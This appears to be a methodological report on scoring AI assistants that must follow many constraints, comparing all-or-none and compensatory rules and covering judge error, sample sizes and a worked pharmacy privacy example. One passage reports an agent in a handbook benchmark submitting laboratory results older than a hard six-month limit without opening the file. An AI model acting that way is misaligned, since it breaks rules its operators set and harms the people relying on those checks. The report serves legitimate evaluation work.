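One reader, Van Matre, described three patients with diabetes who each needed five elements of care. Patient A received all five, patient B nearly all, and patient C none. An all-or-none measure gives B and C the same result. Nolan and Berwick agreed that their measure did not help compare B with C, but said they had designed it to distinguish A from B. They wrote that any such measure suits some purposes and not others.

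That reply seems right, but it is a large concession if the purpose is to find the worst performers. Weng, Hess and Lipner (2011) compared an all-or-none measure with a weighted average for 2,822 US physicians, using ten measures of diabetes care. Of these physicians, 982 (35%) scored zero on the all-or-none measure because none of their patients met all ten. On the weighted average, they were spread over every tenth of the ranking, and 132 were in the top half.

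The two measures agreed much more closely on the best physicians. The top tenth on the all-or-none measure contained 282 physicians, and 263 of them were in the top fifth on the weighted average. Score reliability was 0.78 for the all-or-none measure and 0.91 for the weighted average. The all-or-none measure would need almost three times as many patients per physician to be as reliable, according to the formula for lengthening a test.

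Van Matre also worried that hospitals' scores would eventually bunch together near 100%, and suggested counting defects per million patients. Nolan and Berwick replied that such high scores would be welcome and would call for new measures. They found "per million" contrived for a hospital with 10,000 admissions a year. For an AI assistant that has millions of conversations, defects per million would be a natural unit.

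Another reader, Chelmowski, pointed out that a patient whose yearly foot examination is a week late counts the same as one who hasn't had one for years. Nolan and Berwick answered that this comes from turning a length of time into a yes or no, which other measures do too. They recommended all-or-none measures mainly for things that either happen or don't, such as prescribing a needed drug. The pharmacy's dose rule fits that description better than its word limit, under which 81 words and 300 words count as the same failure.

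Some limits of this sort still have to be strict. In one HANDBOOK.md task, a pharmacy may not submit laboratory results more than six months old, and the results in the folder are one day too old. Gemini 3.5 Flash submitted them without opening the file. The extra day may have made no medical difference, but the agent had no discretion under the handbook, and an agent that never opens the file might miss other problems in it.

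Nolan and Berwick also heard from clinicians who felt they were already trying as hard as they could. They replied that the answer was better systems, not more effort, and that all-or-none measures make organisations responsible for building them. HANDBOOK.md similarly recommends enforcing hard controls outside the model, with software that blocks forbidden actions, because higher reasoning settings didn't reliably prevent violations.

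### What the list contains

An all-or-none result also depends on the number and choice of elements on the list. Vogeli, Kang and Landrum (2009), in *Quality of Care Provided to Individual Patients in US Hospitals*, analysed the records of 2.3 million patients. The share who received all recommended care was 82.8% for heart attacks, 57.3% for heart failure and 41.7% for pneumonia. Patients who were eligible for more elements were less likely to receive them all, and some individual elements had a large effect on the results. These figures therefore don't show that hospitals are twice as good at treating heart attacks as pneumonia.

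In an extreme example, a Japanese study of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), the all-or-none result was almost the same as the result for antibiotics alone. The 178 patients in *Hour-1 bundle adherence was associated with reduction of in-hospital mortality* were supposed to receive five elements of care within an hour. Doctors gave antibiotics in time to 51.1% of them and completed all five elements for 50%, so nearly every patient who got antibiotics in time must have got the rest as well.

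Of the patients who received all five elements in time, 18.0% died, compared with 30.3% of those who didn't. The difference remained after adjusting for other characteristics, although the estimate was very uncertain. The comparison can't show that the full set matters more than the antibiotics alone, because so few patients received the antibiotics in time without the rest.

US hospitals have to report how often they complete a set of sepsis treatments called SEP-1, and they get credit only if they complete every element, according to CIDRAP's *Study finds no link between CMS sepsis bundle, fewer deaths*. In 2023, the government agency that runs Medicare announced that the results would affect what it pays hospitals.

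Critics object that hospitals miss elements of required care more often when patients are harder to treat. *Complex Sepsis Presentations, SEP-1 Compliance, and Outcomes*, a study of 590 patients, found that incomplete care was more common among patients with other serious illnesses, confusion or no fever. Patients who received complete care were less likely to die, but this link disappeared once the researchers adjusted for such differences. A tester who compares the strict scores of two AI assistants has the same problem if one gets harder requests.

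Sepsis Alliance, a patient organisation, defends SEP-1 as the only nationally standardised measure of whether patients receive timely, evidence-based care. It wants hospitals to report outcomes as well. Its defence of SEP-1 is reasonable if the purpose is to check what hospitals do, but it doesn't show that missing any one element on the list should be enough to fail.

The scoring method doesn't always matter for rankings. *Composite measures of quality of health care*, a review, found that hospitals' rankings changed a lot between methods in some studies and hardly at all in others.

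### How often does a conjunctive rule fail the wrong people?

Clinical exams often consist of a series of short stations with simulated patients. Homer and Russell (2021), in *Conjunctive standards in OSCEs*, report that many medical schools require students to pass a minimum number of stations and reach the overall pass mark. They cite earlier research in which expert judges firmly rejected purely compensatory rules, which let high marks at some stations offset low marks at others, for high-stakes clinical exams.

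Requiring students to pass every part of an exam is a problem because each part is less reliable than the whole. Homer and Russell explain that a rule that fails anyone who fails one particular "killer station" is hard to defend because a decision based on a single station is unreliable. *Investigating assessment standards and fixed passing marks in dental undergraduate finals* describes the same tension between educators who believe that students should pass every paper and evidence that compensatory scoring tends to be more reliable.

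Möltner, Tımbıl and Jünger (2015), in *The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components*, estimated how often such a rule gives the wrong result. At Heidelberg University, 147 medical students had to pass three separate exams, each with a score reliability above 0.75. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate how many students truly met the standard in all three subjects. The table scales the results to 1,000 students, and its last column assumes that students resit each failed exam up to twice without learning more.

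| Per 1,000 students | One attempt | Up to three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Below the standard, and fail | 19 | 11 |
| Below the standard, but pass | 4 | 12 |
| Meet the standard, but fail | 34 | 2 |
| Meet the standard, and pass | 943 | 975 |

With one attempt, the rule catches most of the students who fall short of the standard, but nearly two thirds of those it fails meet the standard. This is partly because so few students fall short that even a small error rate among the other 977 produces more wrong failures than right ones.

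Licensing boards can reasonably accept some wrong failures. Buckendahl and Davis-Becker note that policymakers who have to protect the public often prefer failing a qualified candidate to passing an unqualified one. But wrong failures add up with each decisive requirement, which is a good reason to keep the list short. If a test of each hard norm wrongly fails a sound model 1% of the time, independently of the others, five tests will reject about 5% of sound models and 50 will reject about 39%.

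The objection to killer stations is weaker for AI models because they can be tested on the same task far more times than a medical student can. The pharmacy can send its assistant a thousand requests about babies and base the decision on all of them.

Resits, however, are riskier with AI models than with students. Students usually study before they try again, whereas an unchanged model has the same compliance rate every time. An assistant that states a dose in 2% of its replies has a 36% chance of passing a test that requires 50 replies without one. If the developer may run the test three times and keep the best result, the chance rises to 74%.

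A training programme for health workers in Nigeria combined the two kinds of rule and dealt with resits more carefully. According to *Use of Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE)*, trainees learning to insert a contraceptive device had to perform every critical step correctly and score at least 80% on the other steps. Trainees who failed were offered further instruction before another attempt. The equivalent for an AI model would be to change the model, its instructions or the software around it, then test it again on new requests.

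## How much of a strict score is grading error or chance?

An assistant can fail a strict test without breaking a rule if the judge makes a mistake. It can also pass despite breaking rules, either because the judge misses a violation or because violations are so rare that none occur during the test.

### Small errors on many checks

Suppose a judge wrongly fails 2% of the constraints that a reply meets. If each reply has 20 constraints and the judge's errors are independent, a model that never broke a constraint would get a strict score of $0.98^{20}$, or 67%, although its per-constraint score would be 98%.

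| Wrong fails per check | Perfect replies that pass, 4 checks | 10 checks | 20 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 90% | 82% |
| 2% | 92% | 82% | 67% |
| 5% | 81% | 60% | 36% |

Programs are usually more dependable than judges, but they aren't perfect. After Xu and colleagues updated their checking programs, the reference answers to three tasks no longer passed. The researchers kept those tasks and counted them as failures for every model.

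A lenient judge makes the opposite error and misses real violations. Suppose the judge above catches only 60% of them. A reply that breaks one of its 20 constraints still passes 27% of the time, because the judge misses the violation 40% of the time and must also avoid wrongly flagging any of the other 19 constraints. A reply that breaks two constraints passes 11% of the time, and one that breaks three passes less than 5% of the time. Among replies that should fail, those with a single violation are therefore the most likely to pass, and that violation could be a serious one, such as giving a dose for a toddler.

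### Correcting for known error rates

A tester who knows how often a judge makes each error can correct the compliance rate for a single norm. The judge's sensitivity $a$ is the chance that it passes a reply that keeps the norm, and its specificity $b$ is the chance that it fails a reply that breaks the norm. (Some papers swap these names, because they treat the violation as the thing to detect.) If the true compliance rate is $p$, the share of replies that the judge passes is on average

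$$\hat p=a\,p+(1-b)(1-p),\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\frac{\hat p+b-1}{a+b-1}.$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. The correction requires $a+b$ to be greater than 1, meaning the judge does better than chance.

If the pharmacy's assistant follows the dose rule in 80% of its replies, a judge with 98% sensitivity and 60% specificity will pass 86.4% of all the replies. The formula corrects this to (0.864 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.98 + 0.60 − 1) = 80%. The same judge would pass 98% of a perfect assistant's replies, so without the correction, the real gap of 20 points between the two assistants would look like 11.6 points.

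The pharmacy has to estimate the judge's two rates from replies that people have labelled, which adds uncertainty. With $n$ judged replies, $m_1$ labelled replies that keep the norm and $m_0$ that break it, Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as approximately

$$\frac{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+(1-p)^2\,\dfrac{b(1-b)}{m_0}+p^2\,\dfrac{a(1-a)}{m_1}}{(a+b-1)^2}.$$

Suppose the judge marks 1,000 replies, and people have labelled 200 replies that keep the dose rule and 50 that break it. The 95% margin of error on the corrected rate is about 6.5 percentage points. The uncorrected rate is 6.4 points too high, although its margin appears to be only 2.1 points. Judging more replies would not bring the corrected rate's margin below about 5.4 points, so the pharmacy would do better to label more violations.

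*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) calls the denominator, $a+b-1$, $J$ and warns that using the same error rates for several models can amplify bias when $J$ is small. Suppose Models E and F each state a dose in 20% of replies. Model E writes doses in figures, and the judge catches 60% of them. Model F uses phrases such as "half a spoonful", and the judge catches only 30%. The judge passes 86.4% of Model E's replies and 92.4% of Model F's. If the pharmacy corrects both scores with Model E's error rates, they become 80% and 90.3%, so the correction widens a false gap from 6 points to more than 10.

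The formula can also give impossible answers when violations are rare. If a judge that wrongly fails 2% of compliant replies happens to fail only 1.5% of a batch, the corrected violation rate is −0.9%, which implies a compliance rate of 100.9%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the same correction to estimate how often different reviewers made similar points, and it set negative estimates to zero.

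A strict score is harder to correct for grading error than the rate for a single constraint. In the example with 20 constraints, the judge wrongly passes 27% of replies with one violation but 11% of those with two. Its specificity for whole replies therefore depends on whether a model usually violates one constraint per reply or several. The tester could correct the rate for each constraint separately, or have people label a sample of whole replies from every model.

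### When a judge's errors coincide

The figure of 67% for perfect replies assumed that the judge's errors were independent. If no reply received more than one wrong fail, only 60% of perfect replies would pass, and if wrong fails always fell together, 98% would. Correlated errors can make a strict score fairer to a compliant model, but they can also let through more replies with several violations. A judge that misses each violation 40% of the time would miss both violations in a reply 16% of the time if its errors were independent, and up to 40% if they weren't.

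One cause of correlated errors is the halo effect, in which a general impression of a text influences the marks for separate qualities. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured it in essay marking. The language-model judges' median halo was 0.19 on one set of essays and 0.37 on another. The two human raters' values were 0.36 and 0.47 on one set and 0.53 and 0.59 on the other. So language models show the effect, but apparently less than people do. These values depend heavily on the statistical set-up, and with a different one the same human raters' values were between 0.00 and 0.26.

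Taking a majority vote of three judges reduces false failures much more than missed violations. If each judge wrongly fails 2% of kept constraints and their errors are independent, the majority wrongly fails only 0.12%, and about 98% of perfect replies with 20 constraints pass. But if three independent judges each miss 40% of violations, the majority still misses 35%.

Real judges don't make independent errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine judges. By the design-effect formula, they provide as much information as about 2.2 independent judges (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39)). All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. The judges weren't checking constraints, so these figures may differ for judges that do.

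*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) studied verdicts on rubric criteria, which are closer to constraints. It compared three language-model judges with two classifiers that return only probabilities. On the errors that one classifier, Jev, was most confident about, 96% of the language models' verdicts repeated the same wrong answer, compared with the 50% that would be expected if errors were independent. For the other classifier, the figures were 87% and 48%. Passing uncertain cases from a classifier to a language model improved accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge.

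An "error" in that study is a disagreement with human labels, and some of the labels may be wrong. For most of the criteria with several levels, the judges read Rao and Callison-Burch's versions, while the human raters had the original instructions. Some of the shared errors may therefore reflect people and models understanding the question differently.

### Three judges on the same responses

Xu and colleagues compared three judges, which differed in how strictly they graded. Averaged over the 14 models, the strict score was 68.1% with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, 64.3% with GPT-OSS 120B and 61.2% with GPT-5.5. The gap between a single model's highest and lowest scores averaged 7.1 points and reached 8.7.

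The ranking of the models hardly changed from judge to judge. The rank correlation between any two judges was at least 0.97, where 1 would mean an identical order. This is partly because the models' average scores ranged widely, from 53.0% to 76.5%. The judges did rank some models with similar scores in a different order.

The raw agreement rate overstates how well the judges agreed on single constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 gave the same verdict on 94.5% of the constraints they judged, but each judge passes about 90% of constraints, so two judges would agree about 85% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance as a share of the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, was 0.64 for this pair and 0.53 for the pair that agreed least.

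The judges decided about 5.4 constraints per response. If disagreements between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were independent across constraints, the two would disagree on at least one constraint in roughly a quarter of responses. The strict scores they gave differ by only 7 points, probably because some disagreements offset each other and others occur in responses that fail anyway.

A company choosing between models can therefore use any of the three judges, provided that it uses the same one throughout and doesn't rely on small gaps between scores. The choice of judge matters more if the company has a fixed pass mark. If the mark were 70%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would pass with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge (76.8%) but fail with GPT-5.5 (68.1%) or GPT-OSS 120B (69.5%). The judges may also make the same mistakes, so their agreement on the ranking doesn't prove that it is right.

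### Do judges notice failures?

*MCJudgeBench* compares judges with human labels on 653 constraints from 141 requests. People labelled 555 as fully met, so a judge that always answered "yes" would be right 85.0% of the time. Only three of the 11 judge set-ups did better, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 85.8%.

The judges are still more useful than one that always says yes, because they find some failures. The benchmark also gives each judge a score for each label, which combines how many of that label's cases the judge finds with how often it is right when it uses the label. A judge that always says yes would average 0.31 over the three labels. The real judges averaged between 0.44 and 0.64, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 the highest. They were best at recognising constraints that a response had met, worse at recognising failures, and worst at recognising partial compliance, which most of them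 marked "yes" more often than "partial".

Judges are also inconsistent. When each judge answered the same question five times, with randomness in its output, it gave conflicting verdicts on 3% to 35% of constraints, depending on the judge. The most consistent judge was Claude Haiku 4.5 without step-by-step reasoning. Switching reasoning on made it more accurate but raised its inconsistency from 3% to 14%. With randomness switched off, rearranging the judge's instructions without changing their meaning altered between 3% and 11% of verdicts. A consistent judge isn't necessarily a good one, though, since a judge that always answered yes would be perfectly consistent.

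Judges may miss even more when violations are subtle. In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) gave models 38 research briefs, each with five to eight hard constraints, such as a budget limit or a minimum sample size. In some conversations, the user kept asking for improvements, such as a more novel design or one more component. A judge scored the final proposal from 0 to 4 on how well it kept the constraints, where 2 or less means at least one clear violation.

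Human raters checked 109 of the proposals without knowing which model had written them.

| | Judge's score 2 or less | Judge's score above 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People found a violation | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| People found none | 2 | 77 | 79 |

The judge caught only five of the 30 proposals with violations, or 17%. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the judge also read the model's closing statement about its own compliance, which the raters didn't see. The raters also differed widely, with three people flagging 31, 46 and 86 violations in the same 55 proposals. Even so, a separate judge that marked each constraint found none violated in a set of 486 where people found 27.

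The correction formula can't make up for a judge this weak. The judge flagged 7 of the 109 proposals, or 6.4%. Its 5 catches out of 30 are compatible with a true catch rate from about 7% to 34%. Even if the false alarm rate were known exactly, a 6.4% flag rate could mean that anywhere from 13% to 81% of proposals contained a violation.

The choice of judge also made a large difference here. When users pressed for improvements, Claude Opus 4.6 gave 4.3% of proposals a score of 2 or less, and GPT-5.4 gave 26.6%. People rated 41 of these proposals and found a violation in 15 (37%), which is much closer to GPT-5.4's figure. Both judges found that pressure made compliance worse, so the comparison was much more robust than the absolute rates, as in Xu and colleagues' study.

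### How certain is first place?

A perfect judge would still leave sampling error, because a test includes only some of the tasks that a model might face. With $n$ independent trials and a score of $p$, the 95% margin of error is approximately

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

*HANDBOOK.md*, which tests agents that work under long company handbooks, reports a top score of 36.2% from 65 tasks with four trials each. If the trials are independent, $n$ is 260 and the margin of error is 5.8 points. If the four trials of a task always end the same way, the repeats add no information, so $n$ is 65 and the margin is 11.7 points.

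| | Gap or score | Margin if trials are independent | Margin if trials of a task are identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top score | 36.2% | ±5.8 | ±11.7 |
| Gap between first and second place | 2.0 points | ±8.2 | ±16.4 |
| Gap between first and third place | 12.7 points | ±7.8 | ±15.6 |

The true margin lies somewhere between the two columns. It may be nearer the right-hand one, since agents often pass or fail the same task repeatedly, as Claude Opus 5 did on the office tasks that Li and colleagues ran 20 times. The margin could even exceed 11.7 points, because the 65 handbooks are variants of ten base documents, and a model that does poorly on one variant may well do poorly on the others.

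Claude Fable 5 holds both first and second place, at two reasoning settings. The 2-point gap between them is five trials out of 260, which is no real evidence that the higher setting is better. Even if the two settings had matched in every other trial and all five differences had favoured the higher setting, the result would fall short of the usual standard for statistical significance, because five coin tosses all land the same way one time in 16.

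GPT-5.6 Sol came third. Chance could easily explain its gap from first-place Claude Fable 5 if the trials are identical, but not if they are independent. Claude Fable 5's lead is probably real, but confirming it would require comparing the two models task by task.

Adding tasks would narrow the margins more than adding trials. To bring the margin on the top score down to 3 points with four trials per task, the benchmark would need about 250 tasks if trials are independent and nearly 1,000 if every trial of a task gives the same result. These margins cover the uncertainty in generalizing to other tasks of the same kind. For someone who cares only about these 65 tasks, the uncertainty is smaller, and more trials would reduce it.

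### The rule of three

The usual margin formula breaks down when a test finds no violations, because it gives a margin of zero. Suppose the pharmacy sends its assistant $n$ independent requests about toddlers and never gets a dose. If the assistant's true violation rate is $r$, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-r)^n$. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record is the one that makes this chance 5%:

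$$(1-r)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-r)=\ln 0.05\approx-3.$$

For small $r$, $\ln(1-r)$ is close to $-r$, so

$$r\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

By what statisticians call the rule of three, an agent with no violations in 100 requests could still have a violation rate of up to 3%. An agent that never broke a certain rule in HANDBOOK.md's 65 tasks might still break it in up to about 4.6% of similar tasks, assuming repeated trials of the same task always gave the same result.

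The pharmacy needs about 3,000 requests without a violation to show that the assistant keeps the dose rule 99.9% of the time. The assistant has to be considerably better than 99.9% to have a good chance of passing. If it keeps the rule 99.95% of the time, it has only a 22% chance. The pharmacy can make the test fairer by allowing a few violations, as long as it fixes the number in advance and sends more requests.

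| Violations allowed | Requests needed | Chance of passing at 99.95% compliance | Chance of passing at 99.99% compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4,700 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 39% | 97% |
| 5 | 10,500 | 57% | over 99% |

Each row gives an assistant with 99.9% compliance only a 5% chance of passing.

Testing many norms requires more requests for each one. Suppose an assistant breaks each of 20 norms 0.1% of the time, independently, and the pharmacy tests each norm with 3,000 requests. Each norm has a 5% chance of showing no violations, so there is a 64% chance that at least one looks safe when it isn't. To keep this risk at 5% across all 20 norms, the pharmacy has to limit the risk for each norm to 0.25%, which takes about 6,000 requests per norm with no violations.

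That doubles the requests for each norm, and the total could reach 120,000 if every norm needs its own requests. Even an assistant that keeps each norm 99.99% of the time would commit about 12 violations over that many requests, so it would almost never keep all 20 norms without a violation. A pharmacy with a long list of norms therefore has to either allow some violations and test more, or apply the strictest standard to only a few norms.

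The rule of three gives a weaker bound when the judge misses violations. If the judge catches a share $c$ of them, the true violation rate after $n$ requests with none flagged could still be as high as $3/(cn)$. The pharmacy would then need 5,000 requests instead of 3,000 with a judge that catches 60% of violations, and 18,000 with one that catches only one in six, as in Kruthof's comparison.

A judge that wrongly fails 2% of compliant replies will flag about 60 out of 3,000 even if the assistant never states a dose. Someone can read those 60 replies and clear them, but to find violations that the judge missed, people also need to read a sample of the replies it passed.

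### Would the result survive a different wording?

The rule of three also assumes that the test requests resemble the ones the assistant will get in real use. Sending one request 3,000 times could show that the assistant answers that request safely, but parents will ask the question in many other ways.

*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests how much wording matters. Its benchmark, IFEval++, adds nine variants to each of IFEval's 541 requests. Three variants reword the request, three add an instruction that doesn't affect the grade, and three change a detail of the constraint or the task, such as asking for around 450 words instead of at least 400. A model gets credit for a request only if it passes the original and all nine variants.

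| What GPT-5 has to pass | Score |
|---|---|
| Original request | 95.9% |
| Original and three rewordings | 90.4% |
| Original and three versions with a changed constraint or task | 88.7% |
| Original and three versions with an extra instruction | 86.5% |
| All ten versions | 78.4% |

Of the requests that GPT-5 passed in their original form, about 6% failed in at least one of the three rewordings. Over all ten versions, the share rose to 18%. Small models did much worse. Qwen3-0.6B passed 58.0% of the requests in their original form, but only 22.2% in all ten versions.

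A score that requires ten passes will be lower than one that requires a single pass, even if the wording makes no difference. If GPT-5 had an independent 95.9% chance of passing each version, it would pass all ten in 66% of groups. It scored 78.4%, so its failures must cluster in certain groups. Faulty versions could also lower the score, but probably not by much, because the program that screened them for errors caught 99.9% of the mistakes that Dong and colleagues planted in a test of 3,000.

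The exact numbers in a request can also matter. In a trial with Qwen3-8B, changing "at most 600 words" to "at most 610" made many requests fail. The pharmacy should therefore vary the child's age, the symptoms and the medicine in its 3,000 requests, as well as the phrasing.

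## How should results on safety-relevant norms be combined and reported?

If a score combines privacy breaches with overlong sentences, a company can't tell from it whether an assistant is safe to use. This report proposes the seven steps below to avoid that problem, but they are not an established standard.

1. Before testing, sort the norms into hard norms, linked groups that only make sense together, and the rest.
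2. Test each hard norm alone and alongside the other constraints.
3. Report each hard norm's violation rate with an upper bound, highlight the worst, and never average these rates with other constraints.
4. Require every constraint in a linked group to hold, and give partial credit elsewhere.
5. Publish the strict score beside its independence prediction, calculated for each model and each request.
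6. Calculate margins of error by resampling whole tasks, and correct for the judge's mistakes.
7. Release the full table of verdicts.

Parts of this agree with official advice. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU, advises evaluators in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) to measure the components of a skill separately and to check automated scoring against human judgments. But this guidance is mainly for tests of capability. It doesn't cover tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, such as those that measure violation rates.

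### Two models for the pharmacy

Suppose the pharmacy is choosing between Models G and H to answer questions about prescriptions. Its privacy norm forbids telling anyone except the customer which medicine the customer takes. Each reply must also be at most 80 words long, name the nearest branch and give its phone number.

The tester writes 1,000 requests from people asking about someone else's prescription, so every reply could break the privacy norm. Each model answers each request five times.

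| Constraints broken in the reply | Model G | Model H |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 3,750 |
| Word limit only | 1,520 | 600 |
| Phone number only | 130 | 150 |
| Branch and phone number | 110 | 100 |
| Word limit and phone number | 120 | 60 |
| Word limit, branch and phone number | 110 | 90 |
| Privacy only | 10 | 250 |
| **Total** | 5,000 | 5,000 |

Model H has a higher strict score than Model G (75% versus 60%), but it reveals someone's medicine in 5% of its replies, compared with 0.2% for Model G. Over 10,000 conversations like these, that would be about 500 disclosures by Model H and 20 by Model G.

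### Sorting and testing the norms

The privacy norm is a hard constraint because nobody can take back information once it is disclosed. The branch and its phone number form a linked group, for the same reason that the US nursing exam links some answers. The word limit is one of the remaining norms.

The pharmacy should also decide what violation rate it will accept, say 0.5%, before it sees the results. Otherwise, if the more concise model fails, the pharmacy may be tempted to stop treating privacy as a hard norm. Some industries have official limits. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. A pharmacy could use the rate at which its own staff make the same mistake as a starting point.

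Second, the tester tests the privacy norm alone. The tester sends each model another 3,000 requests with no format constraints and gets one reply to each. Model G reveals a medicine three times (0.1%) and Model H six times (0.2%). On this test, both models would meet the pharmacy's limit, even allowing for chance.

So Model H can follow the norm, but follows it far less often when it also has to meet three format constraints. It may be leaving out the question about who is asking to save words. The tester can check this by removing one format constraint at a time. If the violations disappear when the word limit is removed, the pharmacy may prefer to allow longer replies rather than switch models.

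Testing one norm at a time helps to locate a fault, as single-skill questions do in an exam, but the pharmacy should base its decision on the model's compliance rate when it must follow many norms at once.

### Reporting the hard norms

For each hard norm, the report should give the number of violations, the number of requests and replies, the rate and a 95% upper bound. Model G's upper bound is 0.34% and Model H's is 5.8%. (If there are no violations, the rule of three gives the bound.)

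The pharmacy can then approve a model if the upper bound is below the limit and reject it if the lower bound is above the limit. If the limit falls between the two bounds, the model needs more testing. Model G passes, and Model H fails because its lower bound is 4.2%.

Averaging violation rates across norms would hide this failure. If the pharmacy had ten hard norms and Model H broke only this one, revealing a medicine in one reply out of 20, its average violation rate would be 0.5%, which is exactly the limit.

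When there are several hard norms, the headline result should be for the norm whose violation rate has the highest upper bound. The other norms' results should be reported alongside it, because the worst of many results partly reflects chance. If 12 norms all have a true violation rate of 0.1% and the tester sends 3,000 requests for each, the worst result will typically be about six violations, or 0.2%.

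### Scoring the rest

Under step 4, a reply earns half the format marks for keeping the word limit and half for giving both the branch and its number. In this example, every reply with the right number also names the branch, so Model G gets both right in 90.6% of its replies and Model H in 92.0%. Model G keeps the word limit in 65% of its replies and Model H in 85%, so their format scores are 77.8% and 88.5%.

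Model H is better at following format constraints, and the pharmacy should be able to see that. But its marks for format shouldn't offset disclosures.

For one-way dependencies between criteria, like those in ComplexBench, *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) builds a graph of the criteria and adjusts their scores to fit it. For most business rules, a short list of groups of linked rules is probably enough and is easier for outsiders to check.

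### The strict score and its prediction

The strict score still has a use, because its gap from the independence prediction shows how far a model's failures bunch together.

The prediction should allow for some requests being harder than others. For each request, an evaluator can build mixed sets of verdicts by taking the privacy, word-limit, branch and phone-number verdicts each from a different reply. The prediction for that request is the share of these sets in which all four verdicts are passes. This mixing removes any dependence between verdicts within a reply but still accounts for the difficulty of the request.

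| | Model G | Model H |
|---|---|---|
| Product of the model's overall rates | 56.2% | 71.5% |
| Average of the predictions for each request | 58.1% | 73.5% |
| Actual strict score | 60.0% | 75.0% |

The difference between the first two rows, about two points for each model, comes from some requests being harder than others. The remaining gap, 1.9 points for Model G and 1.5 for Model H, comes from constraints that fail together within a reply. Here the linked pair causes it, because a reply that doesn't name the branch never gives its number. A remaining gap of 20 points would be a reason to check for refusals or broken replies.

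This method needs at least as many replies per request as there are constraints. With fewer replies, a tester could multiply the rates for each request instead, but that understates the dependence, for example by a fifth with two constraints and five replies.

### Errors and the table of verdicts

To find the margin of error, the tester draws 1,000 requests at random from the original 1,000, allowing repeats, and keeps all five replies to each request together. The tester then recalculates the score and repeats both steps a few thousand times. The spread of the results shows how much the score would vary with other requests of the same kind.

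Keeping replies to the same request together matters for Model H because all 250 of its disclosures come from 100 requests, with two or three in each. If the tester treated the 5,000 replies as independent, the upper bound would be 5.5% instead of 5.8%. The difference would be larger with more replies per request.

Like the usual margin formula, resampling works badly for rare violations and gives a margin of zero if there are none. Model G's ten disclosures came from ten different requests, and resampling would put the upper bound on its disclosure rate at about 0.30%. The 0.34% bound above comes from an exact calculation, which is safer with so few cases.

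An alternative to resampling is to fit a statistical model with separate terms for the AI models and the test items. NIST, the US standards agency, tried this on 22 AI models and three benchmarks in its report AI 800-3. The method estimated uncertainty more efficiently than approaches without such a model, and it shows how much of the variation comes from each source. For a small team, though, resampling is easier to explain and to do correctly.

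These figures assume that the judge catches every disclosure. If it catches 80%, the estimated rates rise to 0.25% and 6.25%, and Model G's upper bound rises to 0.42%, still within the limit. If the judge catches only half, that bound rises to 0.68%, and the pharmacy can't approve either model yet.

The last step is to publish a table with one row for each verdict, giving the model, request, reply, constraint, result and judge. For this test, the table would have 40,000 rows, which is still a small file. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Science of AI Evaluation Requires Item-level Benchmark Data* that overall scores can't show whether test items are faulty or whether a rise in scores reflects real improvement. They have started OpenEval, a public repository for item-level data.

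Publishing the requests is riskier than publishing the verdicts, because developers may train on the requests, deliberately or not. The tester can release every verdict, publish the wording of only some requests, and use new requests for the next test.

### What each scoring rule would conclude

| Scoring rule | Model G | Model H | Which model it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict score | 60% | 75% | H |
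| Per-constraint score | 88% | 92% | H |
| Weighted average, with 40% of the weight on privacy | 90% | 93% | H |
| CFBench's priority rule, with privacy as the only primary requirement | 93% | 90% | G |
| Format score from step 4 | 78% | 89% | H, for format only |
| Privacy violations (upper bound) | 0.2% (0.34%) | 5.0% (5.8%) | G, and H fails |

The weighted average favours Model G only if privacy gets more than about 60% of the weight and the three format constraints share the rest. Few people would choose a weight that high before seeing the results.

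The safer model scores only three points higher under the priority rule. Someone who saw 93% and 90% might reasonably choose Model H because it was cheaper or faster, without learning that it disclosed medicines 25 times as often.

### Objections

Leaderboards need some way to order models, and few readers will study a table for every entry. A leaderboard could rank only the models that meet every limit, using the format score, and list the others separately with the norm they failed. It could also group models into tiers when their scores are too close to separate, as Chen and colleagues do. If there is room for only one figure about safety, it should be the highest upper bound for any hard norm. That figure leaves out a lot of detail, but good formatting can't improve it.

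People will disagree about which norms are hard. Step 1 doesn't remove the disagreement, but it makes each decision visible, and anyone can use the table of verdicts to sort the norms differently. For example, if the pharmacy sends its replies as text messages that are cut off after 80 words, someone might call the word limit a hard norm. Both models would then fail, since Model G breaks the limit in 35% of replies and Model H in 15%. In doubtful cases, it is sensible to report a norm separately, since this only adds a row to the table.

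Numerical severity scales don't avoid the problem. Rabanser and colleagues give violations a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for low, medium or high severity, then calculate a safety score:

$$1-P(\text{violation})\times E(\text{severity}\mid\text{violation}).$$

An agent that commits a low-severity violation in 4% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a high-severity violation in 1% of tasks. Keeping this score out of the overall average doesn't distinguish the two agents.

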